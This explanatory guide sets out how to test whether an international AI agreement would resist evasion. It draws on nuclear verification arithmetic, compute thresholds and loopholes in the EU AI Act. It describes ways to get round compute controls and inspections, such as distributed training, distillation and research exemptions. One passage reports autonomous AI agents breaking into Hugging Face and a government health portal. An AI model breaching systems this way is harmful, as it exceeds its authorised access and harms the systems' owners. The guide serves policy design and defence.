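# How to test whether an international AI agreement would resist evasion

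## What an AI agreement has to withstand

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they, and the companies under their authority, will develop or use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from exchanging warnings about accidents to banning the building of systems above a certain size. Some parties would have strong reasons to evade an agreement because they expect a military or commercial advantage from the systems it restricts. A government deciding whether to rely on an agreement therefore needs to know how robust it is, meaning how far it would still achieve its purpose if a capable party tried to defeat it. Testing robustness mostly means searching for exploitable gaps, which are features that let a party defeat the agreement's purpose with a level of expense, effort and risk it can accept. Governments and companies sometimes give this job to a red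 team, a group that attacks a plan, rule or device so that others can fix its weaknesses.

The test covers the whole regime, meaning the treaty's rules and the bodies and procedures that apply them, such as inspectors, licensing offices and courts. A carefully drafted ban can fail because nobody funds the inspectors. When no party much wants what a ban forbids, even a vague one can last for decades, and an analyst can learn very little from that record about how the regime would fare under pressure.

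### Four ways to defeat a regime

Evasion is breaking a rule in secret. A restaurant owner evades tax by keeping cash takings out of the books. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, but kept running a large hidden weapons programme.

Avoidance means keeping to the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a town bars lorries heavier than 7.5 tonnes from its centre, and a haulier responds by sending twice as many lorries of 7.4 tonnes. The haulier can do this openly, and the residents have no less traffic than before. Rules that apply only above a numerical threshold encourage this response. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship fleets, the naval powers competed in building cruisers just within the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for smaller warships.

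In a breakout, a party leaves an agreement or openly breaks it, then races to achieve what it forbids before the other parties can respond. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

A country that never joins an agreement can do what the agreement prohibits without violating it, just as a shop a mile outside a town that bans the sale of fireworks can legally supply the whole town. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so none of them violated it by acquiring nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed that it has them).

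The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better inspection helps against evasion but does almost nothing against avoidance, because inspectors would find no violation. Avoidance calls for better drafting. Resistance to breakout depends on how much time passes between the open breach and the forbidden result, and on what the other parties can do in that time. Dealing with outsiders takes inducements to join, or control over something they need to buy.

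A determined party can also combine these methods. It might spend years building up equipment that the agreement permits, which is avoidance, and then break out from a much stronger position than the drafters expected. An audit that checks each method separately could miss this.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification is finding out whether the parties comply. Enforcement is what they or others do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Public debate often confuses the two, but a regime can be strong in one and weak in the other. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The verification worked, but North Korea still had a bomb thirteen years later. The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite weakness. A member can take a complaint to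 the Security Council, but the treaty has no inspectors to establish whether it is true.

Arms control has three main sources of information about compliance. One is national technical means, which are whatever a state can use to observe the other side without its permission, chiefly satellites, radar, seismic sensors and intercepted signals. The US-Soviet treaties of 1972 relied on them almost entirely, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. For AI, a satellite can show a large building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside are calculating.

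In a routine inspection, inspectors visit sites that a party has declared, on terms agreed in advance, and compare what they count and measure with the declaration. In an AI agreement, they would inspect monitored facilities, which are data centres whose chips the party has declared and the inspectors watch. Routine inspection is good at catching false statements about known sites, but by design it does not search for hidden capacity, meaning chips or sites that a party has not declared and inspectors have not found.

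Challenge inspection is meant to fill that gap. One party names a site it suspects, declared or not, and inspectors may go there at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members this right, but no member used it in the first 25 years. This may mean that deterrence worked, or equally that governments find a public accusation too politically damaging. If the second explanation is right, a drafter who copies the clause into an AI treaty should not assume that anyone will invoke it. A party also has to know which site to name, and that knowledge usually comes from national technical means or an informant.

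### Why most proposals control chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. In training, the developer's computers set these parameters by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the parameters slightly. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. The same chips can usually do both. The distinction between the two has also become less clear, because developers now train models partly on attempts that the models generate, and generating those attempts is inference.

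Both activities consume compute, or computing power. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total number of operations measures the size of a training run. For language models there is a well-known approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. FLOP measures the computation used in training and only indirectly what the resulting system can do, because a better method can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

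An inspector cannot observe operations directly, but can calculate the most a site could perform by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Analysts often express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If an inspector establishes that a site holds 1,000 H100s, the site cannot have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days, whatever its owner claims.

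This is the main reason most proposals for limiting AI development, including the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focus on hardware. Advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, in plants that cost billions and take years to build. Large numbers of chips also need buildings and a great deal of electricity. A regime can in principle follow the chips from factory to data centre and count them there.

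Software can't be controlled in the same way. A trained model is a file, which anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost and send abroad in hours, while the original stays where it was. Training methods spread even more easily, through published papers and people who change jobs. An inspector who finds one copy of a model can't tell from it how many others exist.

Counting a site's chips puts an upper limit on the operations it could have run, but does not show whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The count at any single site can also be misleading if a developer uses distributed training, which means training one model on chips at many separate sites linked by ordinary networks. Inspectors can also count only the chips they know about.

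### What exists today

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and none seems close. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

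Binding AI rules exist within single jurisdictions, and the best known is the European Union's AI Act. Governments also restrict exports of advanced chips. The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Export controls can affect what other countries build, but one government imposes them without any commitment from the countries they target.

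On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). Of the four methods, the accord is weakest against the last two, because a signatory that left would risk its reputation but no legal penalty, and every developer that did not sign, including all the Chinese ones, is already outside it. Outside auditors could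 still catch a company that misreports its own practices if they get real access, which would be useful even though the accord is not an international agreement.

The arrangement between the United States and China comes closer to one. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to establish the dialogue formally, hold the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House gave a similar account, but added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

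Recent events had shown an obvious use for the channel. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have needed some way to persuade Beijing that no one had ordered an attack. But the White House did not define an incident, as Stan pointed out, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Experts who spoke to VOA had different triggers in mind. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, while Chan expected a focus on serious physical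 or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The kind of break-in Triolo has in mind, like the one in July, might well fall short of Chan's standard.

The promised November exchange took place, at least between the leaders, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the dialogue for the American side, announced an understanding about military AI. According to AsiaOne, the understanding was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These limits differ, because many military decisions are not major actions, and without a published text we can't tell which one the leaders accepted. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes a more general line from Xinhua, China's state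 news agency, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but did not mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that over a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The United States and China had confirmed that officials would hold a further round of their AI dialogue on the 27th, apparently of November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Whether the meeting took place, and with what result, is unconfirmed. The status of the incident channel is also unconfirmed. Bessent described plans for it in a speech on 10 November but did not indicate whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

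Triolo told VOA that for the channel to carry obligations, each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents to it, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Neither has announced such a threshold. Until they do, a government that did not tell the other about an incident would be breaking no publicly known rule.

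## Deciding how much cheating must be caught, how soon and how surely

A test of whether an agreement would resist evasion starts by setting three numbers: how large a violation inspectors must catch, how soon they must catch it, and how likely they must be to succeed. Governments often call a proposed agreement verifiable, but the word has no definite meaning without these numbers. Almost any agreement passes if inspectors only have to notice an enormous violation eventually, and none passes if they have to find every small one within a day. An analyst who finds a gap also needs the numbers to tell whether it is big enough to matter.

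### The nuclear inspectors' three numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has planned its inspections around such numbers for decades. Its measure of size is the significant quantity, which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in making the bomb.

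The deadline comes from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These worst-case estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested everything else. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary bases its timeliness goals on them. Inspectors should detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The goals can be longer for a state where the agency has concluded that nothing is hidden. Even the strictest goal is a compromise, since a month is about three times the conversion time for plutonium metal.

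Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a given violation within the time allowed. To find it, they must pick the right item to examine, and their measurement must then show that something is wrong with it. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and warns that the actual probability can be lower if the measuring method is weak.

### From a probability to a number of inspections

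Suppose inspectors know of N sites, d of those sites are breaking the rules, and the inspectors have time to visit n of them, which they choose at random. Any one violating site escapes a visit with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all of them escape is approximately

(1 − n/N)^d

If the parties will accept a probability β of missing every violation, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

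n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

This is the IAEA's basic formula for sample sizes. (It is approximate because inspectors do not visit the same site twice in a round, but the error is small for the numbers here.)

If there are 1,000 sites and the required detection probability is 90% (β = 0.1), inspectors need about 206 visits when ten sites are cheating, 684 when two are, and 900 when only one is. A party that needs only one or two sites to cheat is therefore much harder to catch by sampling than one that needs ten. In the IAEA's version, d is the significant quantity divided by the amount of material in each item. For an AI agreement, d could be the number of chips a forbidden training run needs divided by the number that one site could spare for it.

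If ten of the 1,000 sites are cheating, 22 visits give a 20% chance of catching at least one, and 67 visits give a 50% chance. Raising the chance from 50% to 90% triples the number of visits needed.

These figures assume that inspectors always notice a violation at a site they visit. If they catch only half of the violations at the sites they visit, ten cheats require about 411 visits instead of 206. With two cheats, the inspectors cannot reach 90%, because even if they visited all 1,000 sites once, they would miss both violations a quarter of the time. Sending more inspectors would help only if they revisited sites or brought better instruments.

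The formula also works only if the party doesn't know which sites will be inspected next and can't move things out of the way. The IAEA carries out some inspections on random dates at short notice, and sometimes inspects several facilities at once so that a state can't show it the same material twice. N also has to include every site that matters. In Iraq it didn't, because the secret nuclear programme ran largely outside the places the country had declared.

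*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies the same arithmetic to individual chips. It assumes a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed at the time, and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation. The paper estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take physical inventories. The upper figure is about four times that, which would make it a bigger job than nuclear inspection is today, but not absurdly bigger.

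*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chip inspections are needed to catch runs of different sizes. For an owner with 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes nearly 3,000 inspections a year, while catching a run fifty times larger takes only 60, because the larger run has to use many more of the chips. The calculation assumes that every chip occasionally records what it was computing, so that one accurate record is enough to expose the run. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a joint run, which would make the violation look small in any one audit, so the paper proposes sampling from all owners' chips as a single pool.

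### How long a forbidden training run takes

For AI, the counterpart of conversion time is the time a developer needs to complete a forbidden run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second is a maximum, and chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40% of the maximum, which is a reasonable working assumption, then

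operations per chip per day ≈ 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹

and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long that is for different numbers of chips, with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP alongside.

| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

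Both limits come from real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only four name thresholds. Scher and colleagues set the lowest ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. AI has no agreed significant quantity, and the candidates differ by a factor of a thousand. The 8 kg figure for plutonium has some basis in physics, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, which is why they chose a low number. Choosing 10²⁷ instead would give inspectors of a 10,000-chip site eight years rather than three days to catch a training run before it reaches the limit, but it would also permit all training between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

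With the lower limit, periodic inspection of a large site is close to useless for stopping a run. Under the monthly goal for plutonium, a site with 10,000 chips could complete ten forbidden runs between visits. If a run took three days and left no trace, an inspector who visited on one random day each month would have about a 10% chance of arriving during it. Detection also depends on how long evidence of a run lasts, which *Safeguards Glossary* calls its persistence time. If the chips or the operator's records preserved reliable evidence for a month, the same monthly visit could find it every time.

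But inspections could find a run weeks too late. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make a bomb out of it, while a developer who completes a training run already has the model and can copy it. To stop the run, inspectors have to notice it, confirm that the evidence is good and get someone to act, all before the run ends. At the 10,000-chip site, they have three days to do all this. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests designing inspections to detect runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling continually, so that inspectors catch a run while it is still in progress. On the paper's figures, the number of samples needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to that fraction, so catching a run a quarter of the way through takes about four times as many samples.

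So the large sites need something closer to constant monitoring. The IAEA's rules offer a precedent, allowing continuous inspection of nuclear facilities that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues would likewise give inspectors ongoing physical access to monitored chips, at least at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A regime with a low threshold would therefore need either resident inspectors at every large data centre or instruments that inspectors can trust when they are away.

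Small sites give inspectors more time to catch a large training run. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 16 such chips working alone would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A yearly visit would catch such a run about a fifth of the way through. But their draft also requires approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, which the same 16 chips could finish in 18 days. Yearly visits would do very little to enforce that rule, so a tester should judge the two thresholds separately.

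A drafter can also give inspectors more time by capping processing speed, provided the inspectors can verify the cap. The two proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP both do this, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other at 10²⁰, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A developer computing continuously at the lower cap would need more than three years to reach the limit, and at the higher cap about four months.

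### Seven inspections or three

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a standard of this kind when they tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions from abroad but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Americans were proposing 20 inspections a year and the Soviets three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in spies, but renewed it after the Cuban missile crisis. Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* dates the renewal to a letter from Nikita Khrushchev to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets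 were offering two or three.

The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much the difference between seven and three visits mattered. As an illustration, if 100 tremors a year in the Soviet Union had been impossible to classify and inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven visits would have had a 7% chance of finding a single hidden test, and three visits a 3% chance. Against a series of ten tests, the chances would have been about one in two and one in four. In practice the Americans would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but on these assumptions neither quota comes close to 90%. A government that thought one secret test would be a disaster should have rejected both quotas, while one that worried only about a long series could have accepted either if it believed that a one-in-four risk of exposure would deter Moscow.

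In 1963 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the president in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the talks had reached "a complete impasse" and that there was no sign the Soviets would accept a compromise of five or six inspections a year. But nearly three quarters of Soviet earthquakes, which could set off false alarms, occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas where Moscow had little to keep secret. Wiesner therefore proposed a five-year quota of 15 inspections for the country as a whole and another of 10 for the Kuriles alone, with yearly ceilings of four and three. Khrushchev could have kept his average of three a year for the whole country, and the Americans could have made as many as seven visits in a single year.

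Instead of settling the matter, the two governments signed a treaty in the summer of 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The governments met the verification standard by limiting the ban to tests they could already verify from a distance. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

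### Muffled tests, and whether they would matter

The Americans made this demand because they feared the Soviets could muffle an explosion. If a country sets off a bomb inside a large, deep cavity, much of the energy goes into compressing the gas there, and the seismic waves that escape are weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling, and first proposed it in 1959 as a way to cheat. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the US government maintained in early 1963 that the Soviets could hide underground tests of up to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

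The United States tried the idea in 1966 with a 0.38-kiloton explosion code-named Sterling, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. People then argued from that figure that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a one-kiloton test and escape notice. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study from the research arm of the US National Academies, rejects this argument because nobody can fully muffle a 70-kiloton explosion, and the international monitoring network would detect a one-kiloton signal with confidence anyway. The evidence on larger explosions comes mainly from a Soviet one of 8 to 10 kilotons in a huge salt cavity at Azgir in 1976. The cavity was too small to muffle it fully, and the signal fell by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models fitted to the Sterling result give a factor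 of 50 to 65 for the same explosion.

Two well-measured explosions are limited evidence, and the study reports that experts have disagreed strongly about muffled testing for fifty years. Its seismologists nevertheless judged that secret tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with large reductions in signal were not credible for the countries that worried the United States. The same caution applies to red-teaming an AI agreement. An evasion that works once on a small scale, or in a model, may fail at the scale where it would matter, so the claim that a party could cheat needs testing as much as the claim that inspectors would catch it.

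The study's figures also depend on whose confidence an analyst measures, the monitors' or the cheat's. The National Research Council defines the detection threshold as the size of explosion that monitors would detect with 90% confidence, and puts it well below one kiloton worldwide for an unmuffled explosion. A cheat would want to know what size would probably escape detection. According to a summary by the National Academies, a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America who wanted no more than a 10% risk of detection would have to stay below one kiloton even with full muffling. Neither side can be confident about explosions between the sizes that monitors will almost certainly catch and those that a cheat can almost certainly hide. A regime can still deter cheating in that range, because a cautious government may not want to take a 40% risk of exposure. An audit that reports only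 the 90% threshold leaves out this deterrent effect.

An earlier National Academies panel considered whether a nuclear test small enough to hide would be worth hiding. It did so in 2002, three years after the US Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban negotiated in the 1990s. Its members included three former directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The panel concluded that Russia and China had the best chance of concealing small tests, but that these tests would add little to the threat they already posed. Less experienced states were much less likely to succeed in hiding a significant test. They might learn something from very small tests, but according to the National Research Council, which restated these findings in 2012, they would not master weapons more advanced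 than those they could build without testing.

This pattern was reassuring because no country was both well placed to cheat and likely to gain much from it. The pattern might not hold for AI. Better methods need fewer operations, so the most experienced developers could be the best at hiding a small run and also benefit most from it.

### The price of false alarms

An inspector can also mistakenly report a violation at an honest site. The IAEA sets the chance of such a false alarm before it runs its statistical tests on nuclear material. It generally keeps that chance small, for example 1%, so that its staff do not spend their time investigating meaningless discrepancies.

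Even a 1% chance of a false alarm at each honest site visited adds up over many visits. If inspectors make 206 visits a year and nobody is cheating, they should expect about two false alarms a year, and at least one in almost nine years out of ten. At 5%, they should expect about ten a year. If ten of the 1,000 sites are cheating and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the 206 visits will find about two of the cheaters and produce about two false alarms, so an alarm is about as likely to be wrong as right.

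A false accusation between rival governments forces the accused to either open a sensitive site to clear its name or refuse and look guilty. After a few false accusations, the other governments may stop taking alarms seriously, including the true ones. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but with the same instruments they will then miss more violations.

Short deadlines make this worse. Suppose an AI agreement has automatic monitors that check each of 1,000 data centres once a day. If 1% of checks gave a false alarm, there would be ten false alarms every day. Keeping them to one a month would require a rate of about one in 30,000. It is more realistic to let a cheap monitor raise many suspicions and have people check them before anyone makes an accusation. The IAEA does something similar when it draws a further sample after finding a suspect item. But the second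 check takes time, and the inspectors of a large data centre may have only three days.

### Is the standard just politics?

One can object that this arithmetic doesn't matter, because governments choose the numbers for political reasons. The test-ban talks offer plenty of support for this view. American negotiators complained in *Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations* about a Soviet inspection quota "based on a purely political decision", yet their own figure fell from 20 to 10 and then to seven. Better seismology justified some of that reduction, but Kennedy administration officials could not agree on how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven were both judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures that experts had derived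 from seismic data.

The objection is right that a formula can't determine whether a 10% chance of missing a violation is tolerable. That depends on how much a government fears the violation and what it would face without an agreement. But once a government has chosen a standard, it can use the formula to work out what the standard requires and whether the proposed inspectors could meet it. The formula also makes it harder for people to change the standard later, either to defend a weak agreement or to defeat a good one by always asking for a little more certainty.

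The National Research Council divided the work along these lines in 2012. Its committee reported how large an explosion had to be for monitors to detect it and what a country could gain from a smaller one, and left politicians to decide whether the treaty was in the national interest. Anyone proposing an AI agreement could likewise publish the number of inspections, the delay and the expected false alarms for several thresholds, and let governments choose among them.

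## Reading the wording as an opponent would

Once the parties know how large a violation must be to matter, a tester can read the draft agreement as a hostile lawyer would, looking for wording that allows avoidance. The exercise needs no inspectors or instruments, and a government can do it before anyone signs. It does little against evasion, which doesn't depend on a flaw in the wording.

The reader first writes down, in a sentence or two, what the agreement is supposed to achieve, since otherwise they cannot tell whether some conduct defeats that purpose. They then list every definition, scope clause, exemption, category and duty in the text, and ask of each one what a party could do that would fit the words but defeat the purpose. They rank the answers, putting conduct that does a lot of harm and is easy for the party to carry out at the top, and redraft the clauses that allow it. They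 then go through the whole text again, because new wording can create new gaps.

Suppose a draft says, "No company may train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, except for medical research." A government laboratory isn't a company, so the ban doesn't cover it. A developer could stop just below the limit and sell the model to a buyer who continues the training, and neither would have exceeded the limit alone. A company could train a general-purpose model and claim the exemption because the model will answer medical questions. The drafter might respond by covering public bodies, adding up all the training a model has ever received, and requiring approval for each medical project. A second reading would then show that, if all past training counts, a hospital breaks the ban by slightly adjusting a model trained to just under the limit. The parties will want an exemption for the hospital, and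 the reader will have to examine that too.

### Three tiers of avoidance in the EU AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, read the EU's AI Act as an opponent would. They kept a suspected gap only if exploiting it would comply with the letter of the Act, go against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm. They call such conduct "avoision", a legal term for behaviour on the line between avoidance and evasion. They took the Act's intent largely from its recitals, the explanatory preamble, which set out the aims of encouraging innovation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

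By some estimates, compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, so a firm has good reason to look for legal ways to escape the duties. The economic test needs adjusting for a treaty, because a company won't spend more on getting round a rule than it would save, but a government that expects a military advantage might spend billions.

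The taxonomy has three tiers, which depend on how much of the Act a firm escapes. Some conduct takes the firm outside the Act's scope. The Act covers AI systems, which it defines as machine-based and designed to operate with some autonomy. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could have a person receive the system's advice and make the final decision, then argue that the system has no real autonomy. People tend to accept such advice even when it is wrong, so the risk would remain. But the same definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, so a firm would struggle to persuade a court that its system escapes the Act because it only recommends. Before redrafting a clause, a tester should ask how the other side's lawyer would answer the firm's argument.

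In the next tier, a firm fits itself into an exemption. The Act exempts systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label its work as research, keep the findings to itself, and later use the results in its products. Yew and colleagues cite the international whaling rules as a precedent, because they allow countries to kill whales for science. Japan killed about 330 a year under this exemption. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as scientific research, but this closed the exemption for only about a year. Japan stopped for a season and returned with a redesigned research programme, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

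A firm in the last tier accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, carry extra duties if they pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that they do if they were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Through distillation, a developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well but stays below this threshold. Yew and colleagues add that distributed training could make the total compute hard to measure, giving developers an excuse for not knowing it.

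### Checking three clauses after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, added prohibited practices and clarified the Act's scope. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts 11 changes and concludes that none rolled back anything already in force.

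The 2024 Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the amendment could hardly have removed this exclusion. The drafters included it deliberately, so it isn't a loophole. But copying it into an international agreement on dangerous AI would be a serious mistake, since armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the most likely to want what the agreement forbids. The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes national defence.

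The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP has applied since August 2025 and, if the guide is right, survived the amendment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the exact wording, with additions and deletions marked. The 2024 text makes the threshold harder to evade than the number alone suggests. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A recital also includes in the total the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of the computing behind a distilled model. A developer who stays just under the threshold escapes the automatic presumption, but the Commission can still impose the extra duties if it notices the model and decides to act.

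The Commission's one-third rule comes not from the Act but from guidelines issued in July 2025 for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company may take on a provider's duties if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says an "indicative criterion" of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training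 counts as part of the same model's life.

A hostile reader would notice that the allowance grows with the model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without crossing the threshold. That is as much as a developer can use to train a new model before the Act presumes systemic risk. The reader would also ask whether several modifications in a row, each below a third, count together. More fundamentally, the amount of compute is a poor measure of what a modification does, and researchers have removed the safeguards from open models with very little of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will cross the threshold only in exceptional circumstances. Regulators could still act against a small but dangerous change under the broader test of significance, if they treat the one-third threshold as only an indication.

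If negotiators borrowed these clauses for an agreement on dangerous AI, a rough ranking of the gaps might look like this:

| Clause | Conduct that fits the words | Harm | Cost to the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security exclusion | Build the system for the armed forces | Very high | Very low |
| Research exemption | Train a dangerous model and never sell it | High | Low |
| One-third criterion | Make a small but dangerous change to an existing model | Moderate to high | Low |
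| 10²⁵ presumption | Train just below the number | Moderate | Some loss of ability |
| Definition of an AI system | Add a person who makes the final decision | Low | Low, but the argument is weak |

Another tester might order the middle rows differently. The top two gaps arise because the Act mainly regulates products that reach a market, while a treaty may need to prevent harm that begins as soon as someone trains a system. A drafter who borrows from the Act should therefore work on the scope and exemptions before the numbers.

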